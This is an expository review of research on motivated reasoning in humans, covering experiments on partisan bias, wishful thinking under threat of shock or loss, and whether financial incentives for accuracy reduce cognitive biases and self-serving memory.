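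According to Little and Nunnari, Lilley and Wheaton used people as their own benchmark, comparing how they updated on information presented as fact and on the same information presented as a hypothetical, which gives them less reason to defend themselves. People updated less when the information was presented as fact, especially when it was unfavourable. Some of the gap could arise because people accept a hypothetical more readily than they trust a factual claim, but that alone wouldn't explain why the gap was larger for unfavourable information.

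### Assigning the stake at random

Merola writes in *What Shapes Political Information Processing?* that scholars now mostly agree that a test has to manipulate the desire itself, and argues that nobody in political science had yet done so cleanly. The trivia game with randomly assigned partners and opponents is an example of such a test from psychology.

Hubeny, Nahon and Gawronski applied the idea to group identity in *Understanding Partisan Bias in Judgments of Misinformation* (2026). According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Is Information or Motivation to Blame for Partisan Beliefs?*, the researchers gave participants a fake personality test and randomly assigned them to Team Spain, Team Greece or no team. Participants judged statements such as "Spain has produced more Nobel Prize winners than Greece" as true or false. The researchers separately measured how well people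 could tell true statements from false ones and how readily they accepted statements in general. Across two experiments with 1,411 people, the teams didn't differ in prior knowledge, but people more readily accepted statements favorable to their own team than those favorable to the other.

If a team invented minutes earlier can produce this bias, differences in knowledge can't fully explain partisan bias. This doesn't show how much of the bias between real parties comes from motives, because real partisans differ in both knowledge and motives. The personality test may also have given participants some reason to favor their team. Someone who thinks well of herself and learns that she has a Spanish personality might infer something good about Spain.

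Random assignment helps much less when the assigned condition gives participants relevant information. In a 1985 experiment that Kunda reviews, researchers told participants that they had done well or badly on a test of social sensitivity, then had them read one study supporting the test's validity and one questioning it. Those who had done well found the supportive study more convincing. Participants who wanted to be socially sensitive would respond this way, but so would participants who already believed they were, since they would have good reason to doubt a test they had failed.

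Another difficulty is that people may not say what they believe. Druckman and McGrath use the term "motivated responding" for when a participant treats a question about facts as a chance to cheer for her side. A member of Team Spain may tick "true" out of loyalty without being convinced. One way to find out what participants believe is to pay them for correct answers, which researchers have tried with political questions.

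### The same beliefs with less at stake

Researchers sometimes want to study people who already have a stake in the conclusion, so they can't assign it. In 1987 Kunda had men and women read an article claiming that caffeine was risky for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine were less convinced than women who consumed little. Prior beliefs about caffeine could explain that difference, but men who consumed a lot should have shared those beliefs, and they were as convinced as men who consumed little. The difference among women also appeared only when the article described the health risk as serious, so the less convinced readers were those who stood to lose something important if the article was right.

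This is much better evidence than the comparison of smokers with non-smokers, which couldn't separate the effect of having a stake from the effect of prior beliefs. However, it assumes that men and women had the same priors, which may not be true. A woman who has drunk coffee for years and feels well has some evidence against a serious risk to women. A man has no such evidence, and a woman couldn't use her own health to rule out a mild risk that she might not notice. These differences would produce the whole pattern without any motivated reasoning. But one person's good health is weak evidence, so it probably explains little of the pattern.

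B. R. Sherman and Kunda later gave people a detailed account of a study that found caffeine either promoted a serious disease or hindered it. Heavy caffeine consumers were more sceptical than light consumers when the study found that caffeine promoted the disease, and less sceptical when it found that caffeine hindered it. The more sceptical group also listed fewer strengths in the method, but both groups distinguished strong features of the study from weak ones, so the sceptics weren't rejecting it wholesale. The reversal shows that heavy consumers aren't just harder to persuade of anything, but differences in prior belief could also produce it.

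### Tasks with a known answer

Researchers can avoid disputes over how strong a piece of evidence is by setting its strength themselves. They ask for a participant's prior and then give her a signal that is correct with a stated probability, so that Bayes' rule yields one right answer. Little and Nunnari report that people in such studies generally update in the right direction but by the wrong amount. A wrong answer may be an ordinary reasoning error, so it is more useful to compare how people respond to good and bad news of equal strength.

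Researchers can also use a benchmark to test who is most biased. *Bayesian or biased?*, another article by Tappin, Pennycook and Rand, examined the idea that better thinkers are more skilled at defending their politics. The more analytic participants ended up closer to the unbiased Bayesian answer, and the study found little evidence that analytic thinking magnified political bias.

Little and Nunnari describe a neat design from Michael Thaler's *The Fake News Effect* (2020). Participants estimate a quantity by giving the number they think the truth is equally likely to be above or below. They then get a message that the truth is above or below that number, and judge whether the message is reliable. Given their own estimate, both messages were equally likely whether or not the source was reliable, so neither should affect their trust in it. This corresponds to a prior of exactly 50% in the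 worked example, where a reader rates the study as 50% likely to be sound whatever it finds. Participants nonetheless tended to trust messages that pointed towards what they would like to believe.

The design relies on people reporting their medians correctly. Someone who carelessly reports a number lower than her true median will be right to trust a message that the answer is above it. The design also cannot detect wishful thinking that shifted the median before the message arrived.

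Other tasks have a right answer that doesn't depend on priors. For instance, people make mistakes in simple addition when the wrong sum supports a more pleasant belief, and the pattern-recognition experiments of Engelmann and colleagues also use answers that the experimenters can check. Little and Nunnari object to known-answer designs because real news hardly ever comes with a stated reliability. A bias in such a task shows that wishes can distort reasoning, but we can learn little from it about how often they do so when people read a newspaper.

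### Changing the order of the evidence

Little and Nunnari wanted a test that would work with realistic information. Their idea is that order shouldn't matter to an unbiased reasoner, since multiplying odds by the same factors in a different order gives the same product. But if a wish distorts how people process information, it can affect only what they read after acquiring the wish.

In the first experiment, participants read reasons for or against real ballot propositions and learned, either before or after the reasons, which party's members tended to support each proposition. An endorsement from their own party affected participants' voting intentions more than twice as much as a favourable reason did, which many researchers would have taken as partisan bias. However, it made no difference whether the endorsement came before or after the reasons, and the result was precise enough to rule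 out a substantial effect of order.

The second experiment left out the parties and randomly assigned participants to argue for or against a proposition. Among those who learned their side only after reading the information, people arguing for the proposition were about 7% more likely to say they would vote for it than those arguing against. Among those who knew their side from the start, the difference was nearly 12%. Little and Nunnari conclude that having to argue may cause more motivated reasoning than partisanship does.

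An order effect can also have other causes. People remember the beginning and end of a list better than the middle, and someone who knows she will have to argue a case may just be looking for points she can use. To limit the memory problem, Little and Nunnari placed the endorsement or the assigned side only first or last. A null result is also ambiguous, because a wish that multiplies the final odds by a constant produces no order effect. The first experiment is therefore evidence against distorted reading of the reasons, but it leaves open whether partisans bias their conclusions after they finish reading.

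## Accuracy motivation, effort and ordinary reasoning errors

Accuracy motivation is easiest to study with questions where people have no preferred answer, such as the price of the ball in the bat-and-ball problem. If raising the stakes changes someone's answer, the change should come from wanting to be accurate, and any mistakes that remain are ordinary reasoning errors.

### Early evidence that people think harder

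Kunda thought the evidence for accuracy-driven reasoning was strong. It included Kruglanski and Freund's finding that several common biases shrink when people fear being wrong. *The Freezing and Unfreezing of Impressional Primacy* (1985), by Freund, Kruglanski and Shpitzajzen, confirmed this for first impressions in three more experiments. Two of them varied the fear of error by changing how much a wrong judgement would harm the person participants were assessing.

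A smaller bias doesn't necessarily mean better thinking, because nervous people might just give more moderate answers. Philip Tetlock tested this possibility in 1985 by studying people's tendency to attribute behaviour to character even when the person had little choice about how to act. General caution would have weakened participants' conclusions about character regardless of how much choice the person had. Participants who expected to justify their views drew weaker conclusions when the person had little choice, but not when he had plenty.

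In a 1987 study by Tetlock and Kim, participants read people's answers to a personality test, described those people and predicted how they would answer other tests. According to Kunda, participants who expected to justify their views considered more alternatives and drew more connections between traits. Their predictions were also more accurate and less overconfident, partly because of this richer thinking. But when Ruscio (2000) had 112 people make clinical predictions, accountability improved their confidence ratings under some conditions but was unrelated to the accuracy of their predictions.

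In a 1979 experiment by McAllister, Mitchell and Beach, people chose decision strategies that took more effort when they thought the task was important or expected to defend their choices to their peers. But the researchers had given them a list of strategies and told them how likely each was to lead to the right decision. People rarely have such a list, and Kunda argues that wanting to be accurate will reduce a bias only if the person has a better strategy, regards it as better than the alternatives, and can recall it when she needs it.

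Someone who has never learned to combine a base rate with a test result fails the first condition. Someone who knows the rule but trusts her impression of the case more fails the second. A statistics student who uses the rule in exams but doesn't think of it when reading a news story fails the third. Kunda suspected that failures like these explained why some biases had resisted appeals and incentives to be accurate. Her examples include hindsight bias (the feeling that one knew the outcome all along) and judging how common something is by how easily instances come to mind.

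### A month's income for a correct answer

Some economists have objected that people make such errors in experiments only because too little is at stake. In *Cognitive Biases* (2023), Enke, Gneezy and colleagues tested this with 1,236 university students in Nairobi, where they could afford bonuses that were very large by local standards. Each student first answered two questions with no bonus on offer, then two questions of a different kind with a bonus for a correct answer. The bonus was either 130 shillings, about $1.30, or 13,000 shillings, more than the median student's monthly income of 12,000 shillings. The researchers randomly chose which to offer in each session.

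One of the six tasks was the Cognitive Reflection Test, which consists of questions with a tempting wrong answer. For example, a bat and a ball cost 110 shillings together, and the bat costs 100 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 shillings, but it costs 5. Two other tasks were base-rate problems, one in percentages and the other in counts of people, with a diagram.

Another two were versions of the Wason selection task, in which people choose which cards to turn over to test a rule. In the abstract version, the rule was that every card with an even number on one side is green on the other, and the visible sides showed 3, 8, green and brown. The right choice was to turn over the 8 and the brown card, since only those could break the rule. In the familiar version, students had to check whether anyone under 18 was drinking alcohol in a bar. They needed to look at the beer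 drinker's age and the 16-year-old's drink.

The sixth task measured anchoring, the influence of an arbitrary starting number on an estimate. Students judged, for instance, whether sunlight takes more or less than a certain number of minutes to reach Jupiter, and then estimated the time. The starting number was about 20 or about 80, depending on the last digit of their phone number.

The table gives the rounded averages for the first five tasks:

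| Task | Seconds per question, small bonus | Seconds per question, large bonus | Correct, small bonus | Correct, large bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive Reflection Test | 157 | 213 | 38% | 48% |
| Base rates in percentages | 303 | 445 | 11% | 8% |
| Base rates in counts | 369 | 560 | 25% | 33% |
| Selection task, abstract | 175 | 227 | 19% | 14% |
| Selection task, familiar | 106 | 135 | 59% | 62% |

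Across all six tasks, students took 39% longer with the large bonus than with the small one. They took about as long with the small bonus as with none. Even with the large bonus, error rates ranged from about 40% to about 90%. In the anchoring task, raising the starting number by ten raised the average estimate by about five, whichever bonus was on offer.

Only the improvement on the Cognitive Reflection Test was statistically significant. For the two abstract tasks, the data rule out gains of more than 3 or 4 percentage points. For the base-rate task presented in counts, the estimated gain was nearly as large as on the Cognitive Reflection Test and the true gain could be as high as 18 points, so the large bonus may have helped on more than one task.

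Enke and colleagues also showed the results without a bonus to 45 researchers and 23 Harvard students familiar with experimental economics, and offered $100 for the best forecast of the results with a small and a large bonus. On average, the forecasters expected performance to improve by about 25% with the small bonus and by another 25% with the large one. They correctly expected errors to remain common, but 56% of their forecasts fell outside the margin of error around the actual results, and nine in ten of those were too high.

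The students may not have tried very hard. The large bonus led them to spend only 72 seconds more per question on average, and nobody used all 100 minutes available. Overconfidence may be part of the reason, since students rated their confidence in their Cognitive Reflection Test answers at 6.2 out of 7 on average, though most of those answers were wrong. So the experiment is better evidence about the effect of large bonuses than about the effect of thinking for a very long time. Among students with the same bonus, an extra minute on a question was associated with only about a one-percentage-point higher chance of getting it right. This is weak evidence that more time wouldn't have helped, because students may take longer when they are stuck.

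### Why more time doesn't supply a method

One of the base-rate problems is about screening for breast cancer. At age 40, 1% of the women screened have cancer. The test is positive for 80% of women with cancer and for 9.6% of women without it. The question is how likely a woman who tests positive is to have cancer.

Out of 1,000 women, 10 have cancer, and 8 of those test positive. Of the 990 without cancer, about 95 also test positive. So there are about 103 positive tests, and only 8 of them come from women with cancer:

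$$P(\text{cancer} \mid \text{positive}) = \frac{0.01 \times 0.80}{0.01 \times 0.80 + 0.99 \times 0.096} \approx 7.8\%$$

Someone who ignores the base rate will answer 80%. Suppose a large bonus persuades her to spend another two minutes on the problem. If she rereads it, she will see the 80% again, which will seem to confirm her answer. She might sense that the false alarms should matter and subtract 9.6 from 80, which gives about 70%. Or she might multiply 80% by 1% and get 0.8%, which is the chance, before testing, that a woman has cancer and will test positive. She needs to compare the women with cancer who test positive with everyone who tests positive. If she doesn't know to make that comparison, she can't tell from the problem that her answer is wrong.

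The bat-and-ball question is different because the tempting answer is easy to check. If the ball cost 10 shillings, the bat would cost 110 and the two together would cost 120, not the 110 given in the question. Enke and colleagues suggest that this is why effort helped on the Cognitive Reflection Test, while other tasks required "the right way of looking at the problem".

Changing how the problems were presented made more difference than multiplying the bonus by 100. Among students with the small bonus, 11% solved the base-rate problems when the figures were percentages and 25% when they were counts. The counts and the diagram leave less to calculate, since the solver only has to add up the positive tests and find the share that came from women with cancer. In the selection task, replacing coloured cards with drinkers in a bar raised the success rate from 19% to 59%.

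Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2025), in *Reducing the causal illusion*, set out to compare motivation and information. The causal illusion is the belief that one thing causes another when it doesn't. Participants imagined they were doctors and decided, for each of 30 patients, whether to give an untested drug. Patients had a 70% chance of recovery with or without it. Participants then rated the drug's effectiveness from 0 to 100. Some could earn up to £2 for accuracy, losing 2 pence for every point their rating was above zero.

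The bonus didn't reduce the illusion, whether participants learned of it just before giving their rating or before seeing the first patient. Those who learned of it early could have withheld the drug from more patients to get a fair comparison. In another experiment, Vinas and colleagues explained how to judge whether one thing causes another, and this did reduce the illusion in the conditions where it is usually strong. One weakness is that the researchers had also asked the "doctors" to heal as many patients as possible, which gave them a reason to keep using a drug that might work, whatever they could earn for an accurate rating.

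### When extra thought makes judgements worse

Kunda pointed out that a stronger accuracy goal could even make reasoning worse if people believe a faulty method is the best one and are more likely to use it when they reflect. Her example is the dilution effect, in which people make a less extreme prediction from a useful fact when irrelevant facts accompany it, although the useful fact is no less informative.

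Tetlock and Boettger (1989), in *Accountability*, asked 160 students to predict the grade average of a student called Robert. Some learned only how many hours he studied each week, either 31 or 3. Others also read that he was cheerful, played tennis or racquetball a few times a month and had never dated anyone for more than two months. At least 80% of a separate group of students had judged each of these extra facts useless for predicting grades. The researchers promised half the participants confidentiality and told the other half to expect a recorded interview about how they had used the information.

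The average grade at their university was about 3.0. When participants knew only Robert's study hours, both groups predicted a grade about 0.6 points from that average, higher if he studied a lot and lower if he studied little. Adding the irrelevant facts reduced this distance to 0.32 points among participants whose answers were confidential and to 0.11 among those expecting an interview, who had almost stopped using his study hours, the only relevant fact.

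The thoughts participants wrote down before making a prediction suggest that those expecting an interview went wrong by working hard to find meaning in the irrelevant facts. One took Robert's short relationships as a sign of emotional instability that would hurt his grades. Another decided that his cheerfulness meant he was superficial, and a third thought his sport showed high energy.

Caution alone can't explain the result, because when the extra facts were relevant, such as that Robert enjoyed intellectual work, participants expecting an interview made more extreme predictions than the others. Tetlock and Boettger found much the same pattern when participants judged how likely a therapy patient was to be a child abuser. However, each average came from only 20 people. *The impact of accountability on the processing of nondiagnostic evidence* (2006) reports that auditors also show the dilution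 effect, but that in earlier studies accountability didn't change its size. Auditors may be so used to justifying their work that another reminder has little effect.

Tetlock and Boettger also raise the objection that dilution may not be an error. People don't usually mention irrelevant things in conversation, so participants had some reason to assume that the researchers had included the tennis for a purpose. But dilution also occurs in experiments with coloured balls drawn from an urn, where there is a clear right answer. In Robert's case, the assumption might justify looking for a connection, but it hardly justifies the connections that participants found.

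Payment can have a similar effect. Camerer and Hogarth (1999), in *The effects of financial incentives in experiments*, describe a study by Arkes, Dawes and Christensen in which people looked at students' grades and predicted who had won honours. The researchers gave them a simple formula that was right 70% of the time and warned them that it was hard to beat. Unpaid participants mostly used it and were right 66% of the time. Those who earned 10 cents for each correct prediction tended to abandon the formula and were right 63% of the time. The difference is small, and Camerer and Hogarth warn that many findings that incentives do harm are open to dispute and need replication.

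### Which errors yield to effort

Camerer and Hogarth reviewed 74 studies that varied how much participants could earn by performing well. The most common result was no change in average performance, though higher pay often made performance less variable. Pay helped most when a task mainly required attention or persistence. For example, Libby and Lipe tested people's memory for 28 procedures that auditors look for. Paid participants recalled an average of 12.0 and unpaid participants 9.8, but payment made little difference when participants only had to recognise the procedures on a list. Searching one's memory for longer evidently helps more with recall than with recognition.

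Camerer and Hogarth explain this by analogy with economic production. Pay can buy more labour, here mental effort, but how much that effort helps depends on whether people have the "cognitive capital", meaning the knowledge and techniques, that the task requires. People build this capital over days or years, so a bonus announced minutes before a question comes too late to help them acquire it.

Camerer and Hogarth's sample of 74 studies was informal, and they invite readers to treat their conclusions as conjectures. But a systematic review of 131 experiments by Bonner and colleagues, summarised in *Reducing cheap talk?*, similarly found that incentives were less likely to help with judgements and choices than with memory, clerical work or watching for a signal. Camerer and Hogarth also saw little reason to expect very large stakes to help much, and the Nairobi results mostly support this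 view.

Newer evidence suggests that payment slightly improves scores on the Cognitive Reflection Test. Brañas-Garza, Kujal and Lenkei (2015), in *Cognitive Reflection Test*, covered 118 studies with 44,558 participants and found that payment made no difference. Yechiam and Zeif (2023), in *Revisiting the effect of incentivization on cognitive reflection*, instead combined studies that directly compared paid and unpaid participants, which removes many other differences between studies. They found a gain of 0.21 standard deviations, enough to put the average paid participant ahead of about 58% of unpaid ones. The very large bonus in Nairobi produced a gain of about the same size. *Financial Incentives and Performance*, a broader meta-analysis by Cala, Havranek and colleagues, also found that incentives had a weak effect in laboratory experiments, after correcting for journals' tendency to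 publish positive results.

People sometimes judge a statement wrongly because they lack a fact rather than a method, and thinking harder can't supply the fact. People in general are more inclined to believe a statement they have seen before, and *Monetary incentives do not reduce the repetition-induced truth effect* describes an attempt to counter this by paying participants for correct judgements. Participants were right about 52% of the time, little better than guessing, whether they were offered no payment or a high one.

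Missing knowledge might also explain why results on anchoring conflict. Kruglanski and Freund found less anchoring among people who feared making a mistake, and Camerer and Hogarth list anchoring among the biases that incentives can reduce, but the bonuses in Nairobi had no effect on it. Few of the students there probably knew how long sunlight takes to reach Jupiter, so they may have had no better estimate to adjust towards. This is only a guess, because the experiments also differed in how they motivated people.

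Effort seems to correct errors that come from haste, such as settling on a first impression or giving the first answer that comes to mind. It helps much less with errors that come from not knowing the right method or the relevant facts. *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?* similarly suggests that payment may work where the right behaviour is fairly clear and people are just putting in too little effort.

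The same error can come from a lack of effort in one person and a lack of knowledge in another. A doctor who knows Bayes' rule but answers the screening problem in a hurry might correct herself if the stakes were higher, while a student who has never seen the rule probably wouldn't. Incentives could therefore produce a small average improvement even if a few people improve a lot and most don't improve at all.

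## Rewarding accuracy when people want a particular answer

The students in Nairobi had no reason to hope that the ball cost 10 shillings, but someone who finds a lump under her skin hopes that it is harmless. She also wants to judge correctly whether it is serious, because she has to decide whether to see a doctor. Raising the value of being right strengthens her wish to judge correctly, but it doesn't remove her wish for the lump to be harmless.

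Researchers have commonly assumed that people will be less biased when more depends on their judgement, because a comforting mistake would do them more harm. Kunda suspected that the opposite would often happen, because someone who would be badly harmed by a mistake has more reason to make sure that her justification for a comforting belief is a good one. A woman who hopes that a lump is harmless might read about symptoms for a whole evening instead of five minutes, and finish with six reasons to think it harmless instead of one.

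Kunda offered this as an intuition. Some studies of the self-serving bias seemed relevant, but they usually didn't separate the wish to be accurate from the wish to look good to others. Both predictions say the woman will try harder, but they differ on whether she ends up with better evidence about the lump or better excuses for ignoring it.

### A model of the trade-off

Economists have expressed the more common prediction mathematically. *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking* (Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues, 2024) builds on earlier models to describe a person who has glimpsed one of two patterns, one of which may be followed by an electric shock. Her honest belief, *p*, is the probability she would assign to the feared pattern based on the evidence alone. She can talk herself into a different belief, *b*, and she picks the *b* that leaves her best off overall.

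Her belief affects her earnings, because she can win a prize *M* by reporting it. She states a probability and the computer draws one at random. If the computer's number is higher, she gets a lottery ticket with that chance of winning the prize. Otherwise she wins if the pattern is the one in question. Her expected winnings are

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1 + 2pb - b^2\right)M$$

which is highest when *b* equals *p*. Any other belief costs her ½(*p* − *b*)²*M*. Since the gap is squared, a small distortion costs almost nothing and a large one costs a lot.

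Her belief also affects how she feels while she waits. Her dread is *Ab*, where *A*, her emotional stake, combines how prone she is to anxiety, how unpleasant the shock is and how likely the shock is to follow the feared pattern. Finally, deceiving herself takes mental effort, which is λ(*p* − *b*)² in the model. The number λ is larger when she saw the pattern clearly, because a clear view is harder to deny.

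She is best off where a slightly larger distortion would add as much cost as it removes dread:

$$M(p - b) + 2\lambda(p - b) = A$$

Solving for *b* gives

$$b = p - \frac{A}{M + 2\lambda}$$

Her chosen belief is therefore her honest belief minus a shift. Suppose her honest belief is 0.7, her emotional stake is 1 and 2λ is 8. With a bonus of 2, the shift is 1/10, and she believes 0.60. With a bonus of 42, it is 1/50, and she believes 0.68. At the small bonus, a shift of 0.10 reduces her dread by 0.10, while lowering her expected winnings by only 0.01 and taking 0.04 in effort. At the large bonus, the same shift would lower her expected winnings by 0.21, which is more than the dread it removes, so she chooses a smaller shift.

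According to the formula, some bias remains however large the bonus is. The bias should also be larger when the feared outcome is more unpleasant and smaller when the evidence is clearer. Engelmann and colleagues tested all these predictions.

### Feared and harmless patterns

In their first experiment, 60 people in Amsterdam wore an electrode on one wrist. The researchers set each person's shock at a strength that person rated between 7 and 9 on a ten-point pain scale. In each round, participants saw a striped patch for 150 milliseconds and said whether it tilted left or right. They knew beforehand which direction was dangerous. If the patch tilted that way, a shock followed one time in three, within the next eight seconds. Their answers did not affect the shocks, so it made sense to report the tilt as accurately as possible.

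Someone who would rather not have seen the dangerous tilt will lean towards the other answer, so she will be wrong more often when the patch was dangerous and right more often when it was harmless. Engelmann and colleagues measured the bias as the difference in accuracy between dangerous and harmless patches. They kept switching which direction was dangerous, so neither a habit of answering "left" nor prior beliefs about striped patches could produce a difference.

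Three further experiments, run online, replaced the shock with a loss of money from a sum participants received at the start. Two of them also changed the visual task.

| People | Task | Feared outcome | Small and large bonus | Bias, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | One striped patch | Electric shock | €1, €20 | 4.1 |
| 221 | One striped patch | Losing £0.10 or £5 | £0.10, £8 | 16.6 |
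| 426 | Eight striped patches in a row | Losing £1 | £0.05, £10 | 4.3 |
| 407 | 100 red and blue dots | Losing £1 | £0.05, £10 | 8.5 |

Across all participants in the four experiments, people were right about harmless patterns 78.1% of the time and about feared ones 69.8% of the time. Guessing would have given 50%, so fear reduced their advantage over guessing by almost a third. As the model predicts, the bias was larger for patterns that were harder to make out. With electric shocks, it was about 2.5 percentage points for easy and medium patterns and 8 for the hardest.

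The bias doesn't seem to come simply from fear making people careless, because they would then have been clearly more accurate overall in rounds where they had nothing to lose. In the dot task, their accuracy in those rounds was almost the same as their average over feared and harmless patterns, and in the second experiment it was only 2.7 points higher. A mistaken belief that their answer could bring on the loss doesn't seem to explain the bias either. When Engelmann and colleagues asked about this at the end, 81% correctly said that only the pattern mattered, and these people were about as biased as the rest.

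The large bonuses were between 20 and 200 times the small ones. In the first three experiments, participants took longer to answer when the bonus was larger and, where the researchers asked, reported concentrating more. But they didn't become more accurate, and their bias didn't shrink. In the second experiment, the bias was 16.6 points with the small bonus and 17.0 with the large one. The third experiment gives the most precise estimate of the large bonus's effect, with a margin of error running from a reduction in bias of about 1.6 points to an increase of about 1.8. These results support neither Kunda's prediction nor the more common one.

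In the second experiment, when the large bonus was on offer, participants correctly identified 60.3% of the feared patterns, compared with 71.2% of patterns in rounds without losses. Engelmann and colleagues put the expected loss from this bias at £0.87, or about ten minutes' pay on the website where they had recruited participants.

Defenders of the trade-off model could reply that self-deception may take so much effort that even £10 hardly matters. If 2λ were 1,000 instead of 8, raising the bonus from 2 to 42 would shrink the shift by only 4%. Varying the size of the feared loss tests the model separately, because the shift is proportional to the emotional stake whatever the value of λ. Participants were only about 2.7 points more biased when they stood to lose £5 each time than when they stood to lose 10 pence, and the difference could easily have been due to chance. However, their anxiety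 ratings also rose only modestly, from 3.4 to 4.2 out of 5, so the larger loss may not have raised the emotional stake very much. The model can probably fit these results, but only if λ is large enough to make the bonus almost irrelevant.

### When effort can settle the doubt

Participants couldn't inspect a striped patch again once it vanished after 150 milliseconds, however much they wanted to win £10. Judging eight patches in a row took more memory and concentration, but those patches vanished too. In the fourth experiment, participants had to say whether most of 100 dots were red or blue. The majority was never larger than 54 to 46, but the dots stayed on the screen for up to 40 seconds, so anyone willing to count them could find the answer for certain.

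Here the large bonus did improve accuracy, by a little under 2 points. Over the whole group, though, it still didn't produce a clear reduction in bias. Engelmann and colleagues then divided participants by whether they said they had counted:

| Counted the dots | Share of participants | Average time per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 53% | 3.1 seconds |
| Sometimes | 38% | 6.0 seconds |
| Always | 9% | 14.4 seconds |

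The large bonus significantly reduced the bias among people who sometimes counted, but made no significant difference among those who never counted. People who always counted were right 88% of the time and had very little bias at either bonus, presumably because they had too little doubt for their wishes to affect their answers.

Engelmann and colleagues propose that people can deceive themselves freely up to some limit but not beyond it, and that the clarity of the evidence sets the limit. They conclude that people don't weigh the comfort of a belief against its cost in money, which the trade-off model assumes they do. In the earlier example, suppose that a blurred glimpse lets the person move up to 0.10 away from her honest belief of 0.7. She will believe 0.60 whether the bonus is 2 or 42. If the larger bonus leads her to take a better look, and that narrows the limit to 0.02, her bias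 will shrink to 0.02. The trade-off model predicts the same figure but explains it differently. In the revised account, the bonus matters only if it leads her to look again and a second look can give her clearer evidence.

The evidence that money reduces bias by getting people to count the dots rests partly on a comparison between people who chose whether to count, and only 36 of them always did. Perhaps careful people both count dots and resist wishful thinking. But each person was offered bonuses of different sizes, so a general difference in character can't explain why the same people were less biased when more money was at stake. The researchers also varied the difficulty of the patterns, and clearer patterns reduced the bias in all four experiments. So there is good evidence that clarity limits bias, but weaker evidence that money can reduce bias by getting people to count.

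Participants' fear also seems to matter. In a fifth experiment with 600 people, half could lose 50 pence whenever a certain pattern appeared, and the other half could gain 50 pence. Those facing losses had a bias of about 14 points. Those hoping for gains leaned slightly the other way and were about 5 points more accurate when the pattern brought no gain. They may have been hedging, since a correct "no gain" answer still gave them a chance at the accuracy bonus. Earlier laboratory studies of wishful thinking mostly used gains, which may be why they often found little bias for a bonus to reduce.

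### Football fans with $50 at stake

Simmons and Massey (2012), in *Is Optimism Real?*, studied a wish that people already had, rather than one an experimenter created by pairing a striped patch with a shock. They asked 770 American football fans to predict the winner of one National Football League game the coming weekend. About half had to predict a game involving their favourite team. The others, whom the researchers called neutrals, predicted a game involving neither their favourite nor their least favourite team. A correct prediction earned a gift certificate worth either $5 or $50, and participants had to type a sentence stating the amount before they chose.

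With $5 at stake, 81.0% of the fans picked their own team, compared with 75.7% when $50 was at stake. The difference was not statistically significant, but with only about 200 fans at each payment level, the true drop could have been more than ten points.

Some of these fans were right to pick their own team because it was the stronger one, so Simmons and Massey used the betting odds to identify the stronger team in each game. The odds that a fan of the weaker team picked the stronger one were only about a fifth of the odds for a neutral. If 80% of neutrals picked the stronger team, for example, about 45% of the weaker team's fans would. For fans of the stronger team, the odds were about 4.5 times those for neutrals. These gaps were somewhat, but not significantly, smaller with $50 at stake than with $5, and they remained large.

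Fans might still have been willing to give up a chance to win $50 out of loyalty, so Simmons and Massey looked separately at participants who seemed to mean their predictions. These participants put their chosen team's chances above 50%, said they would be more surprised if it lost than if it won, gave the highest possible rating to their own motivation to be accurate, and said they genuinely believed their prediction. Only 313 of the 770 met all four conditions. Among them, fans of the weaker team still had about a quarter of the neutrals' odds of picking the stronger team. Simmons and Massey accept that a small share of the other fans probably didn't believe their own predictions.

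The study is therefore good evidence that most of the optimism was sincere. It is weaker evidence that wishes caused the optimism, because fans may simply have held more optimistic prior beliefs about their own teams. Massey, Simmons and Armor (2011) collected predictions every week through the 2008 season and found that fans remained too optimistic about their preferred teams throughout, although they had an incentive to be accurate and saw the results every week. Experience should have gradually corrected a mistaken prior belief.

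The fans' results also complicate the lesson of the dot task. The fans took an online survey about games for which bookmakers had published odds, so they could presumably have looked up the likelier winner in a minute or two. Evidently, having a way to check the answer isn't enough if people don't use it. A fan who feels sure that her team will win sees no reason to look up the odds, whereas someone looking at 100 dots knows she hasn't counted them.

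Other studies of money and optimism have had mixed results. Engelmann and colleagues cite one by Lench and Ditto in which incentives did not affect people's optimism about misfortunes in their own lives, and experiments by Mayraz and by Coutts in which higher rewards for accuracy did not reduce wishful thinking. But Armor and Sackett found that people were more optimistic about hypothetical events than about real ones, which suggests that real consequences somewhat restrain optimism.

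### Paying people to remember

The clearest evidence that incentives helped comes from studies of memory. In *The Dynamics of Motivated Beliefs* (Zimmermann, 2020), participants in Germany took a short intelligence test of ten visual puzzles, and a computer ranked each of them in a group of ten. They then learned whether they had done better or worse than three randomly chosen members of the group. Two people with the same rank could get different news depending on which three members were chosen, so any difference in how they dealt with the news was not due to ability.

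Right after the feedback, people adjusted their beliefs in the appropriate direction after both good and bad news. A month later, those who had received good news were still more confident than before the feedback, while those who had received bad news had regained most of their confidence. Zimmermann asked other participants to recall their feedback after a month and paid them for accuracy. They remembered bad news less accurately than good news.

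Zimmermann also told some participants, a month after the feedback, that they could earn much more than usual by recalling it correctly. They remembered bad news better than people offered the ordinary amount, which means they hadn't lost the memory altogether. Other participants learned immediately after the feedback that they would have to judge their rank in a month and that their earnings would depend on accuracy. Bad news still had a substantial effect on their beliefs a month later.

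These results fit the idea that incentives work when effort can improve the evidence. Someone who searches her memory harder may recall the unwelcome result, much as someone who counts the dots finds the right colour. The advance warning probably worked differently, by giving people a reason to keep the bad news in mind from the start. Part of its effect may have come from ordinary memorising, as before an exam, rather than from a weaker wish to forget.

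Paying people for accuracy can also fail if the payment is offered late, because they may not realise that their memories are biased. In an experiment by the economist Conlon, participants could revisit some of their earlier experiences in the study. They preferred the positive ones because they enjoyed thinking about them, not because they wanted to deceive themselves. A week later, what they had revisited strongly affected what they could recall. When they then had an incentive to form accurate beliefs about all of the experiences, they relied on what they remembered without correcting for this bias.

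Something similar may happen at work. In *Persistent Overconfidence and Biased Memory*, Huffman, Raymond and Shvets (2022) studied managers who competed repeatedly in a tournament with strong financial incentives and learned each time how they had placed. The managers still made overconfident predictions about their next result. They also remembered their past results as better than they had been, and those with more flattering memories tended to be more overconfident. A manager who sincerely remembers doing well has no reason to lower her forecast, even if she wants it to be accurate. The study observed people in their ordinary jobs and did not vary the incentive at random, so it doesn't show how much worse their forecasts would have been with weaker incentives.

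### Whether trying harder strengthens the bias

None of these experiments found that a bonus made people more biased, but most weren't good tests of the effect Kunda had in mind. She thought extra effort would help people build a case for the conclusion they want, and people can't build much of a case about which way a patch tilted when they saw it for a seventh of a second. Testing her idea requires a question with arguments on both sides and enough time to go through them.

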